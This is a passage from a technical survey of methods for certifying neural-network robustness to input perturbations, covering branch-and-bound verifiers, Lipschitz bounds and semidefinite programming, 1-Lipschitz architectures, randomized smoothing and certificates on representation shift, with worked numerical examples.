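is also true. The verifier expresses z through the inputs, as CROWN does, and adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. Each split neuron has its own β. As with the slopes of α-CROWN, the verifier can stop tuning at any time.

The running example needs no multipliers, but a small variation shows their effect. Suppose the score of a rival class is at most 2x₁ + x₂ on the same input box, in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ over the whole box is 3, at (1, 1), but this point lies outside the case. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) with β = 1 leaves x₁, so the score is at most 1 in this case, and 2x₁ + x₂ reaches this value at (1, −1). Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times as fast with these multipliers as with linear programming.

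In practice, β-CROWN tightens only the bound on the output. The bounds on hidden neurons usually remain those computed before the first split, because there are too many hidden neurons to recompute them for every case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced ways to update them with less computation. Bound propagation has already produced a linear function of the inputs, g·x + h₀, that never exceeds z. In a case with z ≤ 0, the inputs must therefore satisfy g·x + h₀ ≤ 0.

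Relaxed clipping uses the inequality to shrink the input box, with a formula for each coordinate, and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons over the smaller box. Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to a chosen neuron. If the neuron's value is at least a·x + c, its new lower bound is

max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over the box of (a·x + c + β(g·x + h₀)) ].

The bracket is a piecewise linear function of β that bends only where a coefficient aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The program sorts these points and finds the best one exactly. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the variation above, relaxed clipping doesn't shrink the input ranges, because x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 still allows each input to take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping finds the exact bound of 1.

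The table shows the number of subproblems and total time for three sets of problems that Zhou and colleagues solved by splitting inputs. The baseline is α,β-CROWN, and relaxed clipping follows each split.

| Networks | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a stability property | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
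| Computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but each one took longer to process. On the controllers, it reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, and on the computer-systems networks it took 80 per cent longer. It was fastest on the hardest problems. For one quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22, with 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

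The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved instances from 119 to 126 on one benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, where at most 168 could be proved.

### Reusing what a closed case has proved

Ordinary branch and bound discards a case once the verifier closes it, even though the proof may also cover other cases. Suppose the verifier closes a case in which neurons 3 and 8 are active and neuron 5 is inactive, but the proof never uses the split on neuron 5. Then no counterexample has both neurons 3 and 8 active.

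NeuralSAT stores such facts as logical clauses, here "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 8 is inactive". Kaulen and colleagues describe the tool as combining conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern solvers for logical formulas, with a bounding procedure. The logical part sets some neurons to active or inactive. The bounding part checks whether a counterexample is still possible, and if not, the solver learns a clause from the conflict. With the clause above, the solver can set neuron 8 to inactive without splitting in any later case where neuron 3 is active. Conflict analysis can also cancel several splits at once. Katz and colleagues give the example of eight nested splits in which a contradiction already follows from the fifth. The solver can go back to the fifth and skip the alternatives to the sixth, seventh and eighth.

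The same fact can be written as the inequality a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1 in the 0-or-1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding. This inequality is a cutting plane. Every counterexample satisfies it, but some points of the relaxation do not, so adding it tightens the bound. BICCOS infers cuts from branch and bound in this way, while GCP-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer solver. Both are part of α,β-CROWN and include the cuts in bound propagation instead of solving a linear program for every case.

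Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on seven small image classifiers. On one digit classifier, β-CROWN proved 71 per cent of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 71.5 per cent and BICCOS 76 per cent. No verifier could have proved more than 76.5 per cent. On a larger classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the three methods proved 47, 49.5 and 51 per cent. Clipping raised the best result to 51.5 per cent, but the upper limit was 65 per cent, so 13.5 per cent of the images remained undecided.

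### Choosing the next split

The order of splits can greatly affect how long the proof takes, because a poor early choice leaves the same work to do in both cases. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates the effect of each split with a formula that is quick to compute. Filtered smart branching, or FSB, takes the neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, tries each split and computes the resulting bounds.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, went one step further and simulated two successive splits. Since this is expensive, they did it only near the start of the search, for 10 or 15 candidate neurons. In Marabou, a solver descended from Reluplex, they scored a split by how many other neurons it fixes. If it fixes p neurons in one case and q in the other, the score is

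pq / (p + q + 1).

A split that fixes five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while a split that fixes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The simulation can also reveal facts that hold without any split. If a neuron is active both when another neuron has z ≤ 0 and when that other neuron has z ≥ 0, it is active throughout.

With BaBSR as the base rule, lookahead raised the number of problems that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark. This gain may be partly luck, because when Davis and colleagues varied the lookahead depth, Marabou solved 47 problems at setting 5 but only 36 at settings 4 and 6. On digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer problems solved to eleven more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead replaced FSB for the first five rounds. This reduced the time on problems that needed branch and bound by 15 to 24 per cent on average, and α,β-CROWN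 solved two more problems across six networks.

Another way to save time is to skip intermediate cases. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how α,β-CROWN's lower bound changes from split to split. On four of five networks, the bound never fell along at least 97 per cent of the paths through the tree of cases, and on the fifth it never fell along 72 per cent. A bound that is still far below zero will therefore probably need several more splits. Their program makes several at once, then searches back along the path for the point where the bound becomes positive. On 500 problems, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

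### Bounding the margin from above

If the network is not robust, the verifier needs an actual counterexample. Verifiers usually search for one with a gradient attack, which changes the input in small steps that reduce the margin. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, used a nonlinear optimiser instead. They write each unstable ReLU as

z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h·s = 0.

These are the variables of the mixed-integer encoding, except that the condition h·s = 0 replaces the 0-or-1 variable. This condition forces h or s to be zero, so every solution corresponds to a real run of the network, up to a small numerical tolerance. The optimiser may stop at a local minimum, but the margin there is still an upper bound on the smallest margin m*.

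On 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03, this bound was on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for a gradient attack. Li and colleagues also report that their method produced a bound for every image, while the attack produced one for only 42 per cent. That comparison means little, because they count an attack as failed when it finds no counterexample, although any input it tries gives an upper bound. On problems with more than about 120 unstable neurons, mixed-integer programming typically took 100 times as long as their method, but it also proves that its minimum is the true one.

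E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN. When choosing a split, it gives extra weight to cases whose active neurons match those at the optimiser's solution, where the true minimum is likely to be. It stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance, so it can end without a verdict if zero lies between them. Li and colleagues show the benefit of the combined method on only one hard image, which is weak evidence. Their pseudocode also has an error that affects soundness, because it sets the overall lower bound to the largest lower bound of any case. The smallest margin could lie in any open case, so the overall bound should be the smallest lower bound among the open cases.

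### Splitting sets of pixels

Some perturbation sets are more naturally split by which pixels change than by neuron or input range. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 784-pixel image arbitrarily, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² choices of pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) organises these choices into cases. Each case consists of a set F of pixels and a number j, and allows at most 5 − j changed pixels outside F, so if all five changes are used, at least j lie in F.

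A linear lower bound on the margin is easy to evaluate over such a case. The program calculates how much each pixel could reduce the bound, takes the j most damaging pixels in F, and adds the 5 − j most damaging of all that remain. If the result is not positive, it splits the case in one of two ways:

- If F has exactly j pixels, it creates one new case for every pixel outside F and adds that pixel to F, so that j also rises by one.
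- If F has more than j pixels, it covers F with smaller, overlapping sets, chosen so that every group of j pixels lies in at least one of them.

When F contains five pixels and j is 5, mixed-integer programming settles the case. Before the search, the verifier tests sample cases of different sizes to estimate which starting value of j will make the search fastest.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 11 classifiers of digits and clothing, using correctly classified images for which they knew of no successful five-pixel attack. With 30 minutes for each problem, it proved 641 of 740 images robust, against 375 for the best earlier tool. On fully connected networks it proved 367 against 179. The lead on convolutional networks was smaller, 274 against 196, and came mainly from processing many cases at once on a graphics processor. Allowing one more pixel to change can make the problem much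 harder. On one digit classifier, Deng and colleagues proved 47 of 68 images robust to five changed pixels, but only 13 of 59 to six.

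## Certificates from sensitivity bounds and from added noise

Bound propagation and branch and bound have to start afresh for every input. If a single number limits how fast a network's margin can change anywhere, running the network once on an input is enough to certify it. That number is the Lipschitz constant K of the margin, used earlier for changes in the representation and here for changes in the input. The margin falls by at most K times the distance moved, so every input closer to x than

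r = m(x) / K

keeps its label.

Often one knows only a constant L for the whole vector of scores, measured in Euclidean length. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the vector moves, with the maximum reached when one score falls as much as the other rises. The radius is then m(x)/(√2 L), the form central to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). The tutorial also points out that the certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball.

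### The constant of the small network

In the running example, the first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Since z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), this layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The ReLUs never increase the distance between two points. The margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ changes by at most √2 times the length of the change in (h₁, h₂). So K is at most √2 × √2 = 2, and the certified radius at the origin is 2.5/2 = 1.25.

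This radius is exact, because at the input (1.25, 0), just outside the box, both activations are 1.25 and the margin is 0. The ball extends past the sides of the box but does not reach its corners, which lie at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so the certificate cannot prove the network robust on the whole box.

One can instead measure the input change in the ℓ∞ norm. If both inputs move by at most ε, the margin moves by at most 2ε, so the ℓ∞ radius is also 1.25, which covers the box. But multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 4ε instead of 2ε, and therefore a radius of only 0.625. The product is looser because, like interval bounds, it treats the two neurons as independent.

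Using a single constant for all inputs also makes some certified radii smaller than necessary. At (0, 1), the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 0.75, but the nearest input with a zero margin is 1.06 away. The margin falls at its maximum rate of 2 only where both neurons are active, and only one is active at (0, 1).

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The calculation by hand generalises to any feed-forward network. A layer's spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can stretch a vector, which is also its largest singular value. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never increase a distance, so for a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₖ,

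L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

Szegedy and colleagues used this product in their 2013 paper and found it very large. A program can compute it quickly even for a big network, usually with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the norm from above.

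The product is usually loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The errors multiply across layers, so if the bound overstates the stretching by 50% at each of 20 layers, the result is more than 3,000 times too large.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) describes a second error, which comes from the activation functions. The product of the norms is valid for every activation function that never increases distances, including ones that slope downwards, so it can be too large for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes all lie between 0 and 1. For example, the network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), used to illustrate Reluplex in the previous section, computes |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product is 2. The constant would reach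 2 if the activation function had slope 1 on one neuron and −1 on the other, but ReLU never slopes downwards.

### A tighter bound from semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the limits on the slope into a tighter bound, LipSDP. Take any two inputs, and let Δx, Δz, Δh and Δy be the differences they cause in the input, the values entering the activation functions, the values leaving them, and the output. Because the slope of each activation function lies between 0 and 1, every neuron j satisfies

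Δhⱼ(Δzⱼ − Δhⱼ) ≥ 0.

The aim is to show that ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some small ρ, since √ρ is then a valid Lipschitz constant. It is enough to find weights λⱼ ≥ 0 for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σⱼ λⱼΔhⱼ(Δzⱼ − Δhⱼ)

holds for all possible values of Δx and Δh. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the left-hand side cannot be negative either. Both sides are quadratic, and the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming can find the weights that make ρ as small as possible.

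For the network that computes |x|, set ρ and both weights to 1. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

(Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant of 1, half the product of the norms. In the running example it can only confirm the value 2, which is already exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a still tighter variant of LipSDP that couples pairs of neurons, but its bounds can be false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample with two tanh neurons in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). The network closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but any positive number satisfies the coupled condition for a bound. The coupling relies on the assumption that when one neuron's input changes more than another's, its output also changes more. This can fail when the neurons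 are at different points on the activation curve. If one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input changes more, but only the second output changes. The versions of LipSDP with one weight per neuron or one per layer remain valid.

Computation time is the main obstacle. With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. They handled a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying per-layer bounds. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the exact methods listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), including mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, take exponential time.

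A cheaper route is to choose the weights by formula, since any weights that satisfy the condition give a valid bound. Syed and Hu describe a recursion of this kind:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. For each hidden layer with weight matrix W, compute the norm s of WM⁻¹Wᵀ and set λ = c/s, where c is a number between 0 and 2. Replace M by 2λI − λ²WM⁻¹Wᵀ.
3. For the output layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the norm of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

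An earlier method, ECLipsE-Fast, always uses c = 1. For the network that computes |x|, this gives √2, the geometric mean of the true constant and the product of the norms. The bound for this network is √(2/c), so it approaches the exact value of 1 as c approaches 2. But in the running example, c = 1 gives the exact constant of 2, and the bound grows without limit as c approaches 2. The best c depends on the later layers, which the recursion has not yet reached when it fixes λ. Syed and Hu therefore derive several formulas, some of which replace the norm with sums along the rows of a matrix, and combine them. Each bound is valid, so the smallest is too. The memory that ECLipsE needs does not grow with the network's depth, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes, whereas the matrix in LipSDP grows with depth.

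### Networks built to have constant 1

Even an exact Lipschitz constant is of little use if it is large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the constant is small, and the reliable way to get a small constant is to build it into the network.

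A network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, if every layer is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm ensures this, but also shrinks every direction except the one that the layer stretches most. After many such layers, most differences between inputs would almost vanish, and so would the margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve every length. With orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' norms can also be close to the network's true Lipschitz constant.

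There are several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One can add a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and I, but the training then only comes close to orthogonality, so the constant is not exactly 1. A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and passes it through a formula whose result is always orthogonal. The Cayley transform, for instance, uses A = θ − θᵀ and computes

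W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

BRONet, a network from 2025, instead uses

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

which reflects the input. It reverses the part of the vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. Many such layers are now available in a common software library, *Orthogonium* (2026).

Convolutions are harder, because a small kernel that slides across an image corresponds to a very large matrix. BRONet applies its formula to the image's frequencies, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions. They prove that a convolution of a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels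 by one position, and learns only the orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

LipNeXt updates these matrices without a separate θ. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix. That exponential is orthogonal, so the updated matrix stays orthogonal. The program approximates the exponential with a few terms of its series. After each pass through the data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. This method made it possible to train networks with one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On 400 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy rose from 22.9 to 30 per cent when Hu and colleagues made the network four times as wide.

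The activation function also matters. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shortens the vector. To compute |x| with ReLUs, the two layers above needed norms whose product was 2. The MinMax activation preserves length because it only reorders values, taking two and returning the larger followed by the smaller. It can compute |x| with every layer at norm 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MinMax sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the second result from the first and divides by √2. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to some of the channels, which can serve the same purpose.

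Training must also make the margins large. To certify a radius ε, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of at least √2 ε, so one common loss is

max(0, √2 ε − m(x)),

which is zero once the input is certified at ε. Another approach, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is √2 ε above the runner-up's. If the correct class still wins, the input is certified, and ordinary training methods can then aim for this outcome directly.

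This approach does not work for standard transformers, the architecture behind language models, because no finite constant bounds their sensitivity over all inputs. Their attention layers weight each part of the input by scores that are products of the input with itself, so the output can change faster and faster as the inputs grow. Replacing these products with distances or bounded similarities gives a finite bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

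### Making any classifier smooth

Randomized smoothing does not constrain the architecture. It builds a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return for x + η, where each coordinate of η is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To estimate g(x), we apply f to many noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label.

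When noise is added to the input x, the probability that f outputs each label changes gradually with x, even where f's label changes abruptly, because the noise distributions around x and a nearby x′ largely overlap. Earlier papers had used this fact to derive guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from these probabilities.

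Suppose that f returns class A for x + η with a probability of at least p, where p is greater than ½. An attacker moves the input by δ. The question is how far the probability of A can fall. The derivation considers every possible f:

1. The base classifier assigns A to some region of inputs. All that is known is that the noise around x lands in this region with probability at least p.
2. The worst region contains points that are likely under noise around x but unlikely under noise around x + δ. The ratio of the second density to the first grows steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it.
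3. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which contains everything up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. The attacker moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary by ‖δ‖. The probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
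5. This is greater than ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

So g returns A for every input within R of x. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If the attacker moves the input by 1, class A still gets at least 63 per cent of the votes. With an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several classes.

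The argument holds for any f. Without further knowledge of f, no larger radius can be certified, because f might be a linear classifier with the worst-case boundary. In the running example with σ = 0.5, the network labels 99.36 per cent of noisy copies of the origin correctly, assuming its formulas also apply outside the box. This gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of 1.245, which is close to the original network's 1.25 because the nearest part of the decision boundary is a straight line.

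Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate, but its constant comes from the noise and not, as in a 1-Lipschitz network, from the layers. If p(x) is the probability of A at x, step 4 means that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when x moves by δ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. This function is zero when A has half the votes, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), as Brau and colleagues point out.

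### Estimating the vote

The exact value of p is out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, for example 100, and take the most frequent label as A.
2. Classify a larger number n of fresh noisy copies, for example 100,000, and count how often f returns A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p that is at most the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − α.
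4. If p is greater than ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 requires fresh samples because a class that came first in step 1 partly by luck would have an inflated count if the same samples were reused. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive label A and α is 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.145.

Sampling also limits the radius that one can certify. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the true probability of that label could be a little less than 1. If it is p, all n copies receive that label with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The limit grows slowly with n, from 2.5σ with 1,000 samples to 4.35σ with a million.

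Larger noise raises this limit but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones usually misclassifies noisy images. Even so, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.

### What the guarantee covers, and its cost

The certificate applies to g, not to the base classifier f, so a user who certifies g but then runs f once on each image has no guarantee. The label and the radius are also random. With α = 0.001, the procedure has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust.

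Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second point is overstated, because with 100,000 unanimous samples, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on α. The guarantee requires independent samples, so reusing results from one noisy copy to speed up the next can invalidate it. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this problem in networks defined by a fixed point.

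The more serious objection to smoothing is its computing time. Certifying an input takes one run of a 1-Lipschitz network, but smoothing needs about 100,000 runs. On a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, so they certified only 500 images from ImageNet.

Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. The procedure tests statistically whether the leading label is ahead of the second, and abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 samples, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. At α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 samples, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where the correct class may have barely more than half the votes. The exact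 g would still return the right label there, but the sampled version would often abstain. Anyone who needs an answer every time must therefore require more than a bare majority and accept a smaller radius.

### Why boxes are difficult in high dimension

Adding Gaussian noise gives a guarantee for an ℓ2 ball, but many questions about images concern an ℓ∞ box. In d dimensions, the largest such box that fits inside a ball of radius R with the same center has half-width R/√d. Fazlyab and colleagues give the same factor of √d for converting Lipschitz constants from one norm to the other.

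An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is 388. The radius of 1.16 from the example above covers a change of 0.003 in each coordinate, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which a colour value is usually stored. To cover a change of eight steps in each coordinate, R would have to be 12.2. Since R is at most 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would leave very little of the picture.

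Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them removes some of the noise. If doubling the width of an image allows σ to double, R grows in proportion to √d and the half-width of the box stays the same. That half-width is still small, and a better analysis of Gaussian noise cannot enlarge it, because when nothing is known about f except its probabilities under noise, the set of certifiable changes is exactly the ℓ2 ball. Certifying other shapes requires different noise or more information about the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that differs between directions and certifies elongated regions, but also mentions a series of negative results on smoothing.

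### Removing the noise first

Training a large classifier again on noisy images is expensive, and for a model that someone else has trained it may be impossible. Denoised smoothing, which *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) presents as the practical way around this, puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. If D is this denoiser and c an existing classifier, the base classifier is

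f(x + η) = c(D(x + η)).

The proof holds for any f, so it also holds for the combination of the denoiser and c. A poor denoiser lowers the share of noisy copies that c labels correctly, which reduces the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are well suited to this task, and Hu and colleagues credit work from 2022 with introducing them for this purpose. A diffusion model is trained on images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·η, where x is a clean image, η is noise with standard deviation 1, and a runs from 1 (no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). An image with smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, measured on the diffusion model's pixel scale, takes this form when multiplied by √a with a = 1/(1 + σ²). For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. The diffusion model can therefore estimate the clean image from the rescaled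 one at that noise level, and the classifier can then classify the estimate, without retraining either network.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation, because each noisy copy now has to pass through the denoiser as well as the classifier. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages a network's internal features over the noise instead of counting its predicted labels, so the guarantee applies to the representation itself.

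## Proving that a representation barely changes

A guarantee about the representation is most useful when many applications share one encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a representation. For example, developers use CLIP, which places images and texts in a common space, for search, classification and captioning. *GapAttack* (2026) describes such an encoder as a common attack surface, because one altered image can disrupt several applications, including ones unknown to the attacker. Proving each application robust separately would repeat most of the work and could not cover applications that do not exist yet.

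### One bound for every classifier

The bounded shift defined at the start, ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ δ, involves no label. Many encoders scale their output to length 1 and compare representations by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The requirement is then

cos(h(x′), h(x)) ≥ γ for every x′ in S.

For vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the two definitions are equivalent. For example, a similarity of at least 0.5 means a distance of at most 1. If the vectors are not scaled to length 1, cosine similarity ignores differences in their length, so a classifier that depends on length could still change its output.

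A bound δ proved for the encoder applies to every classifier on top of it. As before, the label cannot change if the margin exceeds Kδ, where K is the margin's Lipschitz constant. With δ = 0.1, a classifier with K = 2 needs a margin above 0.2, and one with K = 10 needs a margin above 1.

Similarly, in search, if a document has the unit vector d, its similarity to the query is the inner product of d and h(x), which changes by at most δ when h(x) moves by δ. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this inequality to text search. If a document's similarity is 0.84 and the system accepts anything above 0.70, the document stays accepted as long as δ is below 0.14. Two documents are sure to keep their order if their similarities differ by more than 2δ, because one can fall by δ while the other rises by δ.

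Koomullil's perturbation set is a finite list of rewordings of the query, so a program can embed each one and record the largest distance. The result does not cover rewordings missing from the list.

### Encoders that ignore their input

An encoder that maps every input to the same vector is useless, but it satisfies the definition with δ = 0. An encoder can also do this on only part of its input space. In the small network from earlier sections, h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Around the input (−0.5, 0) with ε = 0.25, both activations are always 0, so the representation is stable but contains no information about the input.

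Koomullil therefore also requires separation between texts that differ in meaning. For each text there are two lists of edits, one that preserves the meaning and one that changes it, for example by negating the sentence or swapping a name. Let R_inv be the largest distance that a meaning-preserving edit moves the embedding, and R_sig the smallest distance that a meaning-changing edit moves it. The selective gap is

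Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv².

The gap is positive when every listed change of meaning moves the embedding farther than every listed rewording. A constant encoder has a gap of 0. Adding edits to either list can shrink the gap but not widen it, so a short list can make an encoder look better than it is.

Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions. A language model wrote 25 rewordings and 15 changes of meaning for each question, and three other models checked them. The gap was positive for 30 per cent of the questions with a commercial encoder and 20 per cent with an open one. These encoders are very sensitive to the wording of short texts, and a rewording can restructure a whole sentence while a negation may add only one word. When Koomullil compared only trivial rewordings, such as punctuation changes, with changes of meaning made by swapping names, the gap was positive for 97 per cent of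 the questions with the commercial encoder.

On paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive in 100 and 98 per cent of cases. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a single changed word to matter less in a longer text. The result comes from 64 paragraphs in one dataset. Rewording these paragraphs still changed the set of top ten search results in 63 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the encoder, so a positive gap doesn't make search results stable.

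### Comparing two copies of a network

Ordinary bound propagation can bound the shift around one known input. Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs in a region Ω at once:

|hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in Ω with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Both inputs now vary, so the verifier must analyze two copies of the network, which is an example of relational verification. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this property for a network's outputs. The property also applies to a representation, which is the output of a network cut off at a hidden layer.

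Bounding each copy separately ignores that the two inputs are close. In the small network, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 in each copy, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 2. Suppose the inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, and write Δ for the difference between the copies. Then Δz₁ = Δx₁ + Δx₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never increases the size of a difference, so Δh₁ lies in the same range, and the bound is ten times tighter. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) introduced these difference variables for all hidden neurons, replacing an encoding that linked the two copies only at the input and the output.

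Whatever the states of the two neurons, Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz can range from a negative l to a positive u, the tightest pair of straight lines around the possible values is

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the upper line is ½Δz + 0.1. Adding the lines for both neurons gives Δh₁ + Δh₂ ≤ Δx₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, but the true maximum is 0.2. The lines are loose in the middle, because they allow Δh = 0.1 even when Δz = 0.

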